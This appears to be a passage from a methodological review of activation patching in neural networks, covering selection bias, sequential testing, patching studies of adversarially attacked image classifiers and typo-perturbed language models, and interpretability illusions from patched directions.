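If an investigator patches thousands of components and reports the one with the largest effect, that component will look important even if none of them is. Rathi and Yu patched every convolutional filter of GoogLeNet, one at a time, for each of 256 attacked images. They found that the largest effects for each image were significantly greater than zero (p < 0.001), but the largest of thousands of values scattered around zero would nearly always be positive. A fairer test would compare each image's largest effect with the largest from the same number of random patches on that image. Rathi and Yu's finding might well pass this test, because their largest effects were far above the average for all filters.

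Zhang and Nanda count an attention head as detected if its effect is more than two standard deviations from the mean over all heads. This is a convenient way to list candidates, but it is not a significance test. GPT-2 small has 144 heads, and if their effects followed a normal distribution, the rule would pick out six or seven of them however small the effects were.

Selection also inflates the reported effect. *MUSE* (2025), on designing experiments with many treatments, describes this "winner's curse", in which estimates chosen for being large tend to exceed the true effects. Suppose 1,000 components all have a true average effect of 0.05, and the investigator estimates each from 100 pairs with an independent standard error of 0.03. The largest estimate will typically be roughly 0.15, about 3.2 standard errors too high. On 100 new pairs, the same component would average about 0.05. *Valuing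 Winners* (2026) finds that this bias is largest with small samples, noisy measurements and near-ties, and that using separate data for selection and estimation brings it close to zero.

It is therefore safest to choose the component using one set of inputs and then measure its effect on a separate set. Different misspellings of the same review should all go into the same set, because they share most of their text. If the claim covers typos in general, the second set should also include kinds of typo that the first did not.

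The alternative is to correct for the number of components. The Bonferroni correction, which Shi and colleagues use when they test many connections, divides the permitted error probability by the number of tests. The bound that gave 738 pairs for one average effect gives ln(2 × 1,000 / 0.05) / (2 × 0.05²), or about 2,120 pairs, for estimating 1,000 effects to within 5 percentage points with 95% confidence in all the results at once. That is less than three times as many pairs, but patching each of the 1,000 components on every pair takes 2.12 million runs. Searching with 200 pairs and confirming one component with another 738 takes about 201,000 runs. The shorter search may miss the best component, but the final estimate is free of selection bias. *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026) lists better methods of screening thousands of neurons as something statisticians could still develop.

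Results from neighbouring layers are not independent evidence. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that an activation copied from a late layer of the clean run already reflects clean values in all the earlier layers. If restoring one position in layer 6 corrects the label, restoring it in layers 7 and 8 may do so only because the same signal passes through them. An effect of 0.6 in each of ten adjacent layers could therefore be a single finding.

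The sample size for most claims is the number of independent inputs, however many patches the investigator applies to each. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) observes that researchers seldom report uncertainty for the components they identify. A simple remedy is the bootstrap, in which the investigator draws inputs at random with replacement, recomputes the average effect, and repeats this many times to see how much the average varies. *Interpreting Model Reasoning through Behavioral Counterfactuals* resamples its prompts 1,000 times in this way. Keeping each input's results for all layers together in every draw preserves the correlation between layers.

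Coppola and Lee's significance tests treat sets of channels as the observations. To compare two of 16 channels using sets of three, they compare the 91 sets that include the first channel but not the second with the 91 that include the second but not the first. These sets overlap and all use the same images, so the p-values don't measure how reliably the difference would recur with new images.

### Checking results while the experiment runs

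A fixed sample size protects against error only if the investigator keeps to it. Someone who checks the average after every 100 pairs and stops as soon as it looks good has many chances to be misled by a lucky run. Asiaee's method of July 2026 allows such checks. It produces a confidence sequence, a series of ranges, one for each sample size. With a probability of at least 95%, all of these ranges contain the true average, so the guarantee holds whenever the investigator stops.

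The simplest version divides the permitted error probability δ among all possible sample sizes. Size n receives δₙ = 6δ / (π²n²), and these amounts add up to δ. The range then extends

√( ln(2/δₙ) / (2n) )

on either side of the observed average. With δ = 0.05 and 738 pairs, this is about 11 percentage points, compared with 5 for a sample size fixed in advance.

A second version gives much narrower ranges when the scores vary little. It tests each candidate value m for the true average with an imaginary series of bets. A gambler starts with a capital of 1 and chooses a stake λ before seeing each score Y, which lies between 0 and 1. The capital is then multiplied by 1 + λ(Y − m). If m is the true average, the bets are fair, and the probability that the capital ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20. The method therefore rejects m once the capital reaches 20.

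Suppose a patch has an effect of 1 on every pair and the gambler always stakes λ = 0.5. In a test against an average of 0.9, the gambler's capital grows by a factor of 1.05 per pair and passes 20 after 62 pairs. Asiaee's rule, which adjusts the stake as the scores come in, needed 64 trials in his test of two identical networks, while the simpler version needed 889. For a set of 13 attention heads in GPT-2 small, he established an average clipped effect of at least 0.9 after 102 prompts with betting and 1,875 without.

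The guarantee covers one average chosen in advance. An investigator who scans many components still has to divide δ among them or state that the ranges ignore the selection. Asiaee recommends reporting the uncorrected estimates alongside the corrected ranges so readers can see how much the selection matters.

Investigators may also want to concentrate on cases where they expect the claim to fail. Asiaee allows this if they draw some interventions from the original population and weight each result to correct for the uneven sampling. With 70% of the draws from the original population, no weight exceeds 1/0.7, or about 1.43. In his tests, targeting rarely reduced the number of trials needed. Confirming a borderline claim took a median of 1,217 trials with plain random sampling, and 1,708 and 3,800 with the two targeted schemes. Refuting a false claim took 88 with random sampling, and 118 and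 201 with the targeted schemes.

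## What activation patching has found

Only a few studies have patched activations between clean and perturbed runs of an image classifier, and most of the newer work concerns language models that generate an answer. In both kinds of network, changing a small part of the activations can have a large effect on the output. The location of that part varies between studies, partly because the researchers patched different things. In the language models, the part with a large effect was often not the part where the perturbation had moved the representation most.

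### First-layer channels that break a classifier

Coppola and Lee applied corrupting patches to the first convolutional layer of three image classifiers. They attacked the images with Auto-PGD, a version of PGD that sets its step size automatically. Without a patch, accuracy on the chosen images was 100%.

In a ResNet-20 trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, corrupting one of the 16 channels lowered accuracy by up to 19 points. Corrupting three lowered it by as much as 98 points, although most sets of three had little effect. In a larger network with 32 first-layer channels, corrupting some sets of four lowered accuracy by more than 50 points. A small network that only had to tell handwritten 3s from 7s was more robust, and Coppola and Lee had to corrupt nearly half of its 16 channels to cause serious errors.

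Coppola and Lee then repeated the ResNet-20 experiment with two other attacks, Carlini & Wagner and HopSkipJump. For these attacks, they had to copy almost all the channels to break the network, but the channels that changed the logits most were largely the same for all three attacks. They conclude that the attacks affect the internal representation in very different ways.

The attacks' different strengths might explain much of this. Auto-PGD maximizes the loss within a fixed limit, while the other two attacks minimize the change needed to flip the label and so tend to stop just past the decision boundary. Suppose the clean logit difference is 4 and all 16 channels contribute equally to its fall under attack. If Auto-PGD lowers the difference to −20, each channel accounts for 1.5, and any three are enough to flip the label. If another attack lowers it only to −0.1, each channel accounts for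 about 0.26. Corrupting 15 channels then leaves the difference at about 0.16, so flipping the label takes all 16. The counts can therefore differ even if the channels play the same part in both attacks. Real channels do not contribute equally, since some sets of three are harmless, but the number of channels needed to cause errors is still a poor way to compare attacks of different strength.

### Single filters in GoogLeNet

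In a student project, Rathi and Yu instead applied restoring patches to one GoogLeNet filter at a time. They aimed each PGD attack at a randomly chosen wrong label. The best filter for each image had an effect about 0.200 higher than the average filter's effect, which was close to zero.

An effect of 0.2 is usually too small to correct the label. If an attack puts the wrong class as far ahead as the correct class had been, a patch needs an effect of more than 0.5 to correct it. Rathi and Yu's attacks were strong, and in the examples they show, the network was at least 99.9% confident in the wrong class. Rathi and Yu also searched for small groups of connected filters, most with only two or three filters each. The groups' average effect was 0.261, not much more than that of the best single filter.

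The best filter usually differed between images, with 184 different filters across the 256 images. When Rathi and Yu kept the clean image fixed and aimed at 256 different labels, they found 54 different best filters. When they kept the target label fixed and varied the image, they found 87. The best filter therefore seems to depend on both the image and the target label, and Rathi and Yu conclude that GoogLeNet has no universal component responsible for adversarial errors. These results are limited evidence about restoring correct labels, because GoogLeNet labelled only 74.22% of the photographs correctly before the attack. For the rest, restoring the clean output would restore a wrong label.

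They also tried to rebuild a clean image using a single filter. Starting from the attacked image, they adjusted the pixels until the best filter's activations approached their clean values. GoogLeNet then labelled 21.86% of the images correctly, up from none. This is weaker evidence than the patching results, because changing the pixels also changes every other filter's activations. An equally large random adjustment would have been a useful comparison.

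### Why "shallow" and "late" are compatible

Of Rathi and Yu's 256 best filters, 254 were in layer 32 or later of GoogLeNet, whose convolutional layers they numbered up to the high fifties. They infer that the network processes clean and attacked images similarly in its early layers and that attacks exploit the later ones. Coppola and Lee, by contrast, emphasise the shallow layers.

The two findings answer different questions. Coppola and Lee asked which first-layer channels are enough to cause an error. They tested no other layer, so their results cannot show that shallow channels matter more than deep ones. Rathi and Yu compared all depths, but they measured how much of the damage disappears when one filter returns to normal while everything else stays perturbed.

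A single layer can look decisive when its channels are corrupted but unimportant when they are restored. In the example where the attack lowers the logit difference from 4 to −20, corrupting any three of the 16 channels flips the label. Restoring three raises the difference only to −15.5, and correcting the label requires restoring 14. The same applies to GoogLeNet's first layer, which has 64 filters. When one is restored, the other 63 still carry the perturbation, and later layers can produce the error from those. A small restoring effect in an early layer is therefore compatible with much of the error originating there.

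Late filters have another advantage in this test, because restoring one may just add evidence for the correct class. Rathi and Yu could have checked this by copying the same filter's activations from other pictures of that class. A fair comparison of depths would also need both kinds of patch at every layer of one network, using filters that make up a similar share of each layer.

### Written words and blurred pictures

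More recent work on images has moved to vision transformers, which divide a picture into patches and process them much as a language model processes tokens. In *Seeing Through Circuits*, Żukowska, Stammer and colleagues (2026) patched the connections between components instead of the components. Their method replaces the activations passing along one connection with those from an altered image, in which an image generator has painted background over the object. If this hardly changes the logit difference, the method drops the connection, then moves on to the next. The remaining connections form a circuit, which should be able to do the task without the others.

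One case Żukowska and colleagues studied is the typographic attack, in which a word written on a picture makes CLIP choose the label that matches the word. They found a circuit for the attack and averaged the difference between attacked and clean activations at each component of the circuit. Removing the part of new activations that pointed in this average direction defended CLIP against the attack. One direction per component worked across many pictures, whereas Rathi and Yu had to look for a new filter almost every time. This difference probably comes from the attacks, since written words are likely to take a similar route through the network whatever the picture shows, while PGD can exploit different features in each image.

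The results of Gao, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) in *A Mechanistic Analysis of Adversarial Fine-tuning of Vision Transformers* bear on whether errors depend on the size of the shift, though the study did not use patching. Training a vision transformer on blurred photographs raised its accuracy on new blurred photographs from 64.9% to 75.3%. The researchers used a second network to express activations near the end of the transformer as a small number of active features, then compared these features for clean and blurred versions of the same pictures. The cosine similarity between the two sets of features had almost the same distribution before and after training. By this measure, blurring shifted the representations about as far as before, even though the classifier made fewer errors. The improvement would be explained if the shift had turned away from the directions that change the label,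 but cosine similarity cannot show whether this happened.

### Where language models move and where restoration helps

Labiosa, Buff and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity, Causality, and Repair Dissociate*, tested five language models with 3.8 to 9 billion parameters on school mathematics problems. They perturbed the problems with typos, scanning errors, stray spaces, changed capitals, speech-like misspellings and homophones. They then mapped the layers where the perturbations moved the representation most, where patching in clean activations restored the correct answer, and where a small trained correction helped.

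For the size of the shift, they averaged the token vectors at each layer and took the cosine distance between the clean and perturbed averages. For restoration, they replaced one layer's perturbed state with the clean one and counted how many of the failed problems the model now solved. They also restored all the layers together, which should rescue every answer, and treated the patching results for a model as reliable only if this full patch rescued at least 80%. Two of the five models passed:

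| Model | Failures rescued by the full patch | Correlation across layers between shift and rescue |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-3.5 | 100% | −0.88 |
| Llama-3-8B | 90% | −0.72 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 67% | +0.03 |
| Mistral-7B | at most 65% | −0.75 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 60% | +0.39 |

In the two models that passed, restoration tended to help least in the layers that moved most. The 80% rule is lenient but sensible. A full patch that misses a third of the failures must have left something perturbed, perhaps because typos changed the number of tokens and the positions no longer matched. The rule also excludes the two models with positive correlations, so the evidence for the general claim comes from Phi-3.5 and Llama-3, with some support from Mistral.

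Labiosa and colleagues report p-values below 0.001 for the negative correlations, but also say that the effective number of independent observations is only 3 to 5, because neighbouring layers have similar values. Even if the two measures ranked the observations in exactly opposite orders, the probability of this by chance would be 1 in 120 with five independent observations and 1 in 6 with three, so the reported p-values are much too small. The result is better understood as two smooth curves in each of two models, one rising with depth and the other falling.

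### Why early restoration would help anyway

One would expect a falling curve even if no layer had a special role in the failures. A language model generates its answer one token at a time, and at every layer the computation for each new token uses stored vectors for the question's tokens. Restoring all the question's vectors at layer 8 of 32 makes the stored vectors in later layers clean, but those in earlier layers still carry the effects of the typos, and every answer token after the first uses them. The later the restored layer, the more stored vectors remain perturbed, from almost none at layer 1 to almost all at layer 31. Labiosa and colleagues do not specify which positions they patched, but their description of substituting a layer's clean state fits this procedure. If they did use it, the negative correlation would follow without any further cause in models like Llama-3, where the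 shift grows with depth.

Their results for a larger model, Qwen2.5-14B, fit this account reasonably well. It passed the 80% rule with 85.0%. Restoring a single layer rescued an average of 73.1% of the failures when the layer was in the first third of the network, 71.1% in the middle third and 42.3% in the last. A random patch rescued 20.5%, so perhaps half of the success in the last third did not depend on the clean activations.

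A classifier that runs once and returns a label has no such stored vectors. Restoring a layer's complete state would rescue every label at any depth, so the rescue rate could not correlate with the shift. The Labiosa curves therefore cannot be applied directly to classifiers.

A similar pattern does appear in classifiers when the patch covers only one position. In a hypothetical ten-layer sentence classifier that takes its label from the last word's vector, a misspelled word passes one tenth of the total harm to the last word at every layer. Restoring the misspelled word after layer 2 prevents eight of the ten transfers, so the effect is 0.8. Restoring it after layer 8 has an effect of 0.2. The sentence's average vector moves further from its clean value at each layer because harm accumulates in the last word's vector. Across layers, the correlation between this shift and the effect of restoration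 is −1, even though every layer does the same amount of damage.

*Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) gives an example of this spreading in a vision transformer trained to count objects. The researchers copied the vector for a second object into the run on a picture that had only one. This changed the count from 1 to 2, but only in early layers. In the middle layers, copying the vector for the first object, which was in both pictures, produced the same change. Information about the second object had evidently reached the first object's position by then. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks* (2026) describes a transformer that classifies sounds. Replacing the output of any one of its first three feed-forward blocks with that from another recording was enough to raise "vacuum cleaner" above "rain". These experiments exchanged activations between different inputs,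 not between clean and perturbed versions of one input, but the spread of information poses the same problem in both cases.

To find which layer causes the damage, an investigator can restore only what that layer adds to the vectors and leave the earlier damage in place. In the ten-layer example, this would correctly give each layer an effect of 0.1. Restoring a layer's complete state instead measures how much of the harm could still be prevented at that point.

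### The puzzle of Phi-3.5

The spreading account works well for Llama-3, where the shift starts small and grows, but Phi-3.5 is harder to explain. Labiosa and colleagues describe its shift as large "at the embedding and early layers" and then partly absorbed, and they found that restoration worked best at layers 1 to 8. If both shift size and rescue rate are high in the early layers, they should be positively correlated across layers, but the reported rank correlation is −0.88. If the same eight of the 32 layers had the largest shifts and the highest rescue rates, the correlation could not be lower than about +0.13, however the other 24 ranked.

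The figures can be reconciled if the early spike is very narrow. Suppose the shift is 1.00 at the embedding (the layer that turns tokens into vectors, before the first transformer layer), drops to 0.42 at layer 1 and then rises slowly to 0.50 at layer 32. Half of the initial shift has gone by the end, and a straight line fitted to the values slopes slightly downwards. Phi-3.5 meets both criteria, with between 34% and 60% of the shift gone and a slope of zero or less. But in this example the shift rises from layer 1 onwards. If the rescue rate falls steadily from the embedding to the last layer, the rank correlation between shift and rescue rate is −0.82, close to the reported value.

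These numbers are invented, and the real curve may have a different shape, but it must be similar enough that the shift in Phi-3.5 is fairly small through most of the layers where restoration worked best. The correlation is also weak evidence about the spike itself, because a rank correlation gives that one layer no more weight than any other. The largest shift could be at the embedding, where restoring everything would amount to correcting the typos in the question, and the correlation would still be strongly negative.

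### Where failures become visible

Labiosa and colleagues also compared the shifts for problems the model got wrong after perturbation with the shifts for problems it still got right. In Phi-3.5, the two groups hardly differed in the first 15 layers for most perturbations. They separated around layers 20 to 27, and the difference peaked in the last five layers at 0.4 to 0.6 standard deviations, or about 0.9 for homophones. If the values are normally distributed, differences of 0.4 to 0.6 correspond to an AUROC of 0.61 to 0.66. In the other four models, the difference was also concentrated in deep layers.

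So the shift predicts failures best in layers where restoration works least well. Every perturbed problem has altered tokens, so in early layers the problems the model gets wrong may look much like those it still gets right. In later layers, the representation increasingly reflects the answer the model will give, and a different answer comes with a larger shift. The late shift is therefore partly a sign that the error has already happened.

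The size of the shift is also a poor guide when comparing models. On three other kinds of typo, the final-layer shift in Llama-3 was about 4 to 5 times that in Phi-3.5. Yet Llama-3 still solved 87 to 90% of the problems it had solved without typos, while Phi-3.5 solved only 60 to 72% of those it had solved. These results rule out ranking the models by the raw size of the shift. They do not show that Llama-3 tolerates larger shifts, because cosine distances from different networks are not on a common scale.

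### Adapters at the flagged layers

The practical question behind the maps was where to put a repair. Labiosa and colleagues trained adapters, which are small additions to a model's weights, on perturbed mathematics problems with the correct solutions. They adapted about five neighbouring layers at a time and trained each adapter from three random starting points. The table gives the average change in accuracy on perturbed problems, in percentage points, for the three models whose results they considered usable:

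| Layers adapted | Phi-3.5 | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–4 | −1.4 | −0.6 | −2.5 |
| 5–9 | −0.9 | −4.0 | −6.4 |
| 10–14 (8–11 in Qwen) | −5.3 | −7.8 | – |
| 15–19 | −3.5 | −3.4 | −2.7 |
| 20–24 (20–23 in Qwen) | −0.1 | −0.3 | +0.4 |
| 27–31 (24–27 in Qwen) | +0.2 | +0.3 | +1.1 |
| All layers | −8.6 | −13.6 | −9.9 |

Adapters hurt performance in the early layers, where restoration had worked best. The table does not support the abstract's stronger claim that the flagged layers are the most damaging places for an adapter. Restoration peaked at layers 1 to 8 in Phi-3.5 and at layer 1 in Llama-3, but adapters in later layers did the most harm. In a second round of training that included layers 10 to 14 of Llama-3, adapters there lowered the score by 12.2 points. In Qwen2.5-7B, the worst place for an adapter had been flagged in advance using statistics of the model's weights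 and gradients, not by patching, which had failed the 80% rule on that model.

Labiosa and colleagues attribute the harm to "cascade disruption", in which an early adapter changes the input of every later layer, even on clean problems that the model was handling well. They found that adapters changed the later representations of clean inputs, and that the earliest adapters changed them most. But adapters at layers 0 to 4 were among the less harmful, so total disruption does not by itself determine the harm. Within each model, more disruption was still associated with lower accuracy, with rank correlations of −0.43 to −0.66, though each is based on only six groups of layers.

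Adapting every layer also lowered accuracy on clean problems, by 8.1 to 14.1 points. The training may therefore have damaged the models' ability to solve problems, most of all in the middle layers, regardless of where the perturbations acted. In any case, a failed adapter does not refute a successful patching result, because the patch inserts the exact clean activations for one problem, while the adapter has to learn a single correction for all problems, including clean ones.

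The test most relevant to classifiers used MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions that the model answers without a long written solution. Labiosa and colleagues ran it on Phi-3.5 and Qwen2.5-7B. Accuracy fell by 1.8 points for one group of layers, 10 to 14 in Phi-3.5, and changed by no more than 0.4 points for any of the other eleven groups. They explain the contrast with the mathematics results by proposing that small disruptions accumulate over a long solution. If so, an adapter in a classifier's early layers should do much less harm than the mathematics results suggest.

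An earlier version of the experiment had seemed to show a large benefit. The researchers had limited each solution to 100 tokens, which often cut it off before the final answer, and scored such solutions as empty. An adapter at layers 15 to 19 of Phi-3.5, trained to keep the representation stable, appeared to gain 7.3 points. With a limit of 512 tokens, the same adapter lost 3.5 points. Another adapter, in Qwen2.5-7B, went from a gain of 11.6 points to a loss of 7.5. The adapters had appeared to help because their solutions were shorter, and so more likely to fit within the limit even when they were less accurate. The same error can arise in any patching study that scores generated answers, but not in one that scores a classifier's label, which cannot be cut off.

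### Failures that patches rescue in one model only

Han, Rizk and Santosh (2026), in *Fragile Reasoning*, made milder changes to the same kind of mathematics problem, replacing the characters' names or rewriting numbers, for example "$5" as "5 dollars". Across 677 pairs of problems, these changes turned a right answer into a wrong one in 45.1% of cases for Mistral-7B, 33.5% for Llama-3-8B and 28.8% for Qwen2.5-7B. For 60 of these failures from each model, they restored the activations at the token positions that differed, one layer at a time.

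This rescued 43 of the 60 failures in Llama-3, three in Mistral and none in Qwen. Han and colleagues conclude that Llama-3's failures are localised and can be interrupted at a bottleneck, while Mistral's and Qwen's spread through many parts of the network.

The zero for Qwen is suspicious. If the tokens line up, restoring every differing position at the earliest layers is nearly the same as giving the model the original problem, which it had solved. Almost all failures should then be recoverable there, even if the damage spreads widely in later layers. The zero suggests that the patch left some of the difference in place. Rewriting "$5" as "5 dollars" reverses the order of the number and the unit and can change the number of tokens, which shifts every later word to a new position.

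Han and colleagues don't report a full patch or a random one, which would have helped to settle this. In Labiosa and colleagues' experiments, the full patch rescued 90% of failures in Llama-3, but only 67% in Qwen2.5-7B and at most 65% in a later version of Mistral. Patching worked best on Llama-3 in both studies, so part of the contrast may reflect how well the procedure works on each model. That probably doesn't explain all of it, because 67% is well above zero.

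Han and colleagues also tried setting the output of one component to zero. In Qwen, zeroing a feed-forward block rescued 29 of the 60 failures, although restoring clean activations had rescued none. They take this as evidence that these blocks cause the failures. But they counted a failure as rescued if zeroing the block at any one of the 28 layers corrected the answer. If disturbing a layer at random corrected an answer 2% of the time, independently at each layer, 28 attempts would rescue about 26 of the 60 failures (43%). Without a comparison with random disturbances, 29 rescues is not clearly more than chance.

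The researchers then tried to repair the failures, for instance by adding the average difference in activations between original and altered problems to the model's activations. This corrected 12.2% of the failures in Llama-3, 7.2% in Qwen and 5.2% in Mistral. The order agrees with their prediction that localised failures are easier to repair, but only Llama-3 is in the localised category, and its lead over Qwen is less than two standard errors.

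### An index of growing divergence

Han and colleagues also tested whether failures can be predicted from how the two versions of a problem diverge through the layers. At each layer, they converted the activations into next-token probabilities, as if that layer were the last, and measured the divergence between the probabilities for the two versions. Their index is the share of layer-to-layer steps at which this divergence increases, counted from the first layer where the most probable token differs. In all three models, the index was higher on average for failures than for other pairs, but its AUROC was at most 0.679.

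Knowing only the type of change predicts the failures about as well or better. Rewritten numbers caused many more failures than new names. From the published failure rates, and counting every pair that did not turn from right to wrong as stable, one can calculate the AUROC of a rule that simply ranks all rewritten numbers above all new names:

| Model | Failures, new names | Failures, rewritten numbers | AUROC of the index | AUROC of the type of change |
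|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 27.3% | 63.1% | 0.679 | 0.68 |
| Llama-3-8B | 23.5% | 43.8% | 0.593 | 0.61 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 18.2% | 39.6% | 0.560 | 0.63 |

The overall figures are weak evidence that amplification from layer to layer causes the errors, because they could arise merely from rewritten numbers causing both more growth in the divergence and more failures. The index might still help predict failures among problems with the same type of change.

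### Attention heads that respond and heads that matter

Chan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How Perturbations Propagate*, studied smaller components, the 144 attention heads of GPT-2 small. They replaced 30% of the tokens in passages with random ones, or shuffled the tokens within a stretch of similar length. Both changes preserve the token count, so the positions still match. The researchers then restored the output of one head at a time and measured how much of the lost predictive accuracy returned.

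Restoration worked best in heads that tend to copy, that is, to raise the probability of whatever token they attend to. Across heads, the correlation between a copying score and recovery was 0.736 for random tokens and 0.603 for shuffled ones. With one average per head and adjustment for layer and the size of the head's weights, the correlations were 0.733 and 0.505. Chan and colleagues rightly caution that this does not establish a mechanism specific to copying. Patching a head shows the effect of restoring it, but the comparison between heads is only an association, because nobody changed how much a head copies while keeping its other properties fixed.

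There is also a simpler explanation for why restoring copying heads works. The clean output of such a head carries information about the original tokens almost directly to the prediction. Restoring it may help by supplying words that the perturbation removed, whether or not the disturbance to the head caused much of the damage. Replacing 30% of the words at random also changes a text's meaning, so these results are less relevant to a classifier's errors on misspelled reviews than the typo experiments are.

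A head that responds strongly to a perturbation is not necessarily one whose restoration helps. Chan and colleagues measured whether each head's attention became more spread out or more concentrated. This change correlated only weakly with the copying score associated with recovery (0.134 for random tokens and 0.248 for shuffled ones). In an earlier experiment on the same model, emilyzfliu, in *Input Perturbations Propagate Differently*, disabled the heads whose attention changed most, one at a time. Under random token replacement, disabling any of these heads had no notable effect on the output. Under random character changes, disabling either of two heads in the last layer brought the output closer to the clean one. When the tokens were shuffled, disabling either of two selected heads made the output worse, so their altered attention seems to have been compensating for the perturbation,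 and returning it to normal might have done harm.

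## When a successful patch points to the wrong mechanism

A patch can produce the expected label through a mechanism that the network does not use on any ordinary input. Suppose an investigator resets a misspelled review's representation along one direction to its value in the correctly spelled review, and the classifier then labels the review correctly. The typo may still have caused the error some other way, because neither the clean run nor the perturbed run produced the patched state, and later layers may respond to that state in a way that they never respond to a real review. Random patches and other common controls can miss this problem because the patch does have a large and specific effect.

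### How patching one direction can activate another

A restoring patch along a unit vector v adds −(v · Δ)v to the perturbed representation. The patch can change the label only if the perturbation moved the representation along v, since otherwise v · Δ is zero, and the later layers respond to movement along v. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, pointed out that v can have both properties by combining two unrelated directions, each of which supplies one.

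Let n be a direction along which the perturbation moves the representation but which the later layers ignore. Let d be a direction to which the later layers would respond but along which the perturbation causes no movement. Both have length 1 and are at right angles to each other. Makelov and colleagues call n disconnected and d dormant. Patching along either one alone does nothing. But if v = (n + d)/√2, then v · Δ = (n · Δ)/√2, and the patch adds

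−(v · Δ)v = −½ (n · Δ)(n + d).

The later layers are unaffected by the part along n, which leaves a shift of −½ (n · Δ) along d. The size of this shift depends on the movement along n, even though the perturbation had changed nothing along d.

Makelov and colleagues give a tiny network as an example. For an input x, its three hidden units take the values (x, 0, x), and its output is twice the second unit plus the third, which equals x. Let 1 be the clean input and −1 the perturbed one, and let the sign of the output be the label:

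| State | Hidden units | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Clean run | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Perturbed run | (−1, 0, −1) | −1 |
| Third unit restored | (−1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Direction (1, 1, 0)/√2 restored | (0, 1, −1) | 1 |
| First and second units both restored | (1, 0, −1) | −1 |

Restoring the direction (1, 1, 0)/√2 works as well as restoring the third unit, but it does so by switching on the second unit, which is zero in both ordinary runs. The last row suggests restoring the whole plane that contains the direction as a check. Doing so has no effect here, which would be surprising if the perturbation had done its harm in that plane.

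### A direction in GPT-2

Makelov and colleagues found the same thing in GPT-2 small. In their test sentences, Mary and John go to a store and John gives something to someone, so the next word should be "Mary". Earlier research had found that attention heads in layers 7 and 8 signal whether the repeated name came first or second, and that heads in later layers use this signal to copy the other name. The feed-forward block of layer 8 lies between these two groups of heads and contributes almost nothing.

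The researchers looked for the signal with distributed alignment search (DAS), which uses gradient descent to find the direction whose patch best produces a chosen output. They ran it on the feed-forward block and on the residual stream, the running sum to which every block adds its output. They then patched between sentences that differed only in the order of the names. For each patch, the table gives the share of the logit difference removed, where 100% brings it to zero, and the share of answers flipped. The "connected part" of a direction is what remains after removing the component that has no effect on the relevant later computation.

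| Patch | Logit difference removed | Answers flipped |
|---|---|---|
| Direction in the feed-forward block | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Its connected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole feed-forward block | −8% | 0.0% |
| Direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Its connected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |

Patching one direction in the block removed nearly half of the logit difference, while patching the whole block slightly increased it. Feed-forward blocks have many disconnected directions. This one has 3,072 inner activations, which a matrix reduces to 768 numbers, so changes along at least 2,304 dimensions have no effect on later computation. When Makelov and colleagues replaced the block's weights with random ones, they still found a direction, with an even stronger effect, so the direction depends little on what the block had learned. They expect to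 find such directions in most feed-forward blocks that lie between two communicating components. They recommend searching in the residual stream instead, then checking which components write to the direction and which use it.

### The reply

Wu, Geiger and colleagues, several of whom had developed DAS, reproduced the main GPT-2 figures in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (2024) but rejected the word "illusion". They argue that a good direction can also have a large disconnected part, because nothing forces a network's activations to avoid the dimensions that later layers ignore. Their example is the third unit of the tiny network, which everyone agrees carries the signal and whose connected part is (0, 0.4, 0.2). When they patched only that part from an input of 5 into an input of 1, the output was 1.8 instead of 5, so the test would reject the correct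 unit.

This argument depends on how the vector is scaled. The vector (0, 0.4, 0.2) has a length of about 0.45, but Makelov and colleagues define a patch using a direction of length 1. Rescaling the vector to length 1 makes the output 5 and removes the gap, which Wu and colleagues expected to widen. The gap also disappears for the illusory direction, because this network's output depends on only one direction in the hidden layer, and every connected part is a multiple of it. The test therefore rejects both directions without rescaling and accepts both with it, so the tiny network can't settle whether the test works. In GPT-2, where the block's output has 768 dimensions, the test did distinguish the two directions.

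Wu and colleagues' other objections are stronger. They say that a patch that flips 4.2% of answers is weak evidence of anything, since the model gets 91.6% right. The logit difference can also halve without changing any answer, for example when a probability falls from 0.505 to 0.5025. Makelov and colleagues anticipated this objection and argued that three components with such an effect would together flip the answer. Wu and colleagues also criticise a second experiment, on facts such as the location of the Eiffel Tower, which fitted a direction to one pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. Such a direction may only force one particular answer. An investigator would make the same mistake by fitting a restoring direction to a single misspelled review and testing it on that review.

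The remaining dispute is mostly about how to describe the feed-forward block. It may play no part in the task, or it may contain two subspaces that both carry the signal and cancel each other out. Makelov and colleagues accept that the second description is possible but find it implausible that every block along the way would contain such a pair. Wu and colleagues consider the direction a real discovery about a distributed representation, much as x − x + x copies x in two ways. Someone investigating classifier errors can often leave this question open. If restoring a whole block corrects no labels, a repair that returns that block to its clean state won't either, whichever description is right.

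### Harmless and pernicious divergence

*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) treats the problem more generally, calling a patched state divergent if it lies outside the set of states that natural inputs produce. Some divergence is almost unavoidable. For example, suppose the natural states fill a disc of radius r around zero. Taking the first coordinate from (r, 0) and the second from (0, r) gives (r, r), which is about 1.41r from the centre and so outside the disc. The paper proves that patching coordinates can produce a state outside the natural set unless that set is a box aligned with the axes. It also measured three common methods, including DAS and adding an average difference, and patched states had moved away from the natural ones in all three.

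Divergence is harmless to most claims if it doesn't affect the later layers. It is "pernicious" if it activates a hidden pathway, a part of the network that is inactive on natural inputs but changes the output when the patch switches it on. The paper builds a small example in which class A has the states (1, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1, 0), and class B has (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1). One later unit computes ReLU(h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄), which is zero for all four. Adding the average difference between the classes, (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5), changes the output to A for both B states. For (0, 0, 1, 0), the change comes entirely from this normally inactive unit. For (0, 0, 1, 1), the unit stays inactive, and the change comes from a unit that class A also uses. The same vector can therefore succeed through a normal pathway on one input and a hidden one on another, so an investigator has to check individual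 inputs.

The paper suggests moving the patched state to the nearest mixture of natural class A states, and reports that the label then no longer changes. In this example, though, that check is too strict. It also rejects the successful patch that did not involve the silent unit, because the halfway point between the two class A states, (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0), is not classified as A.
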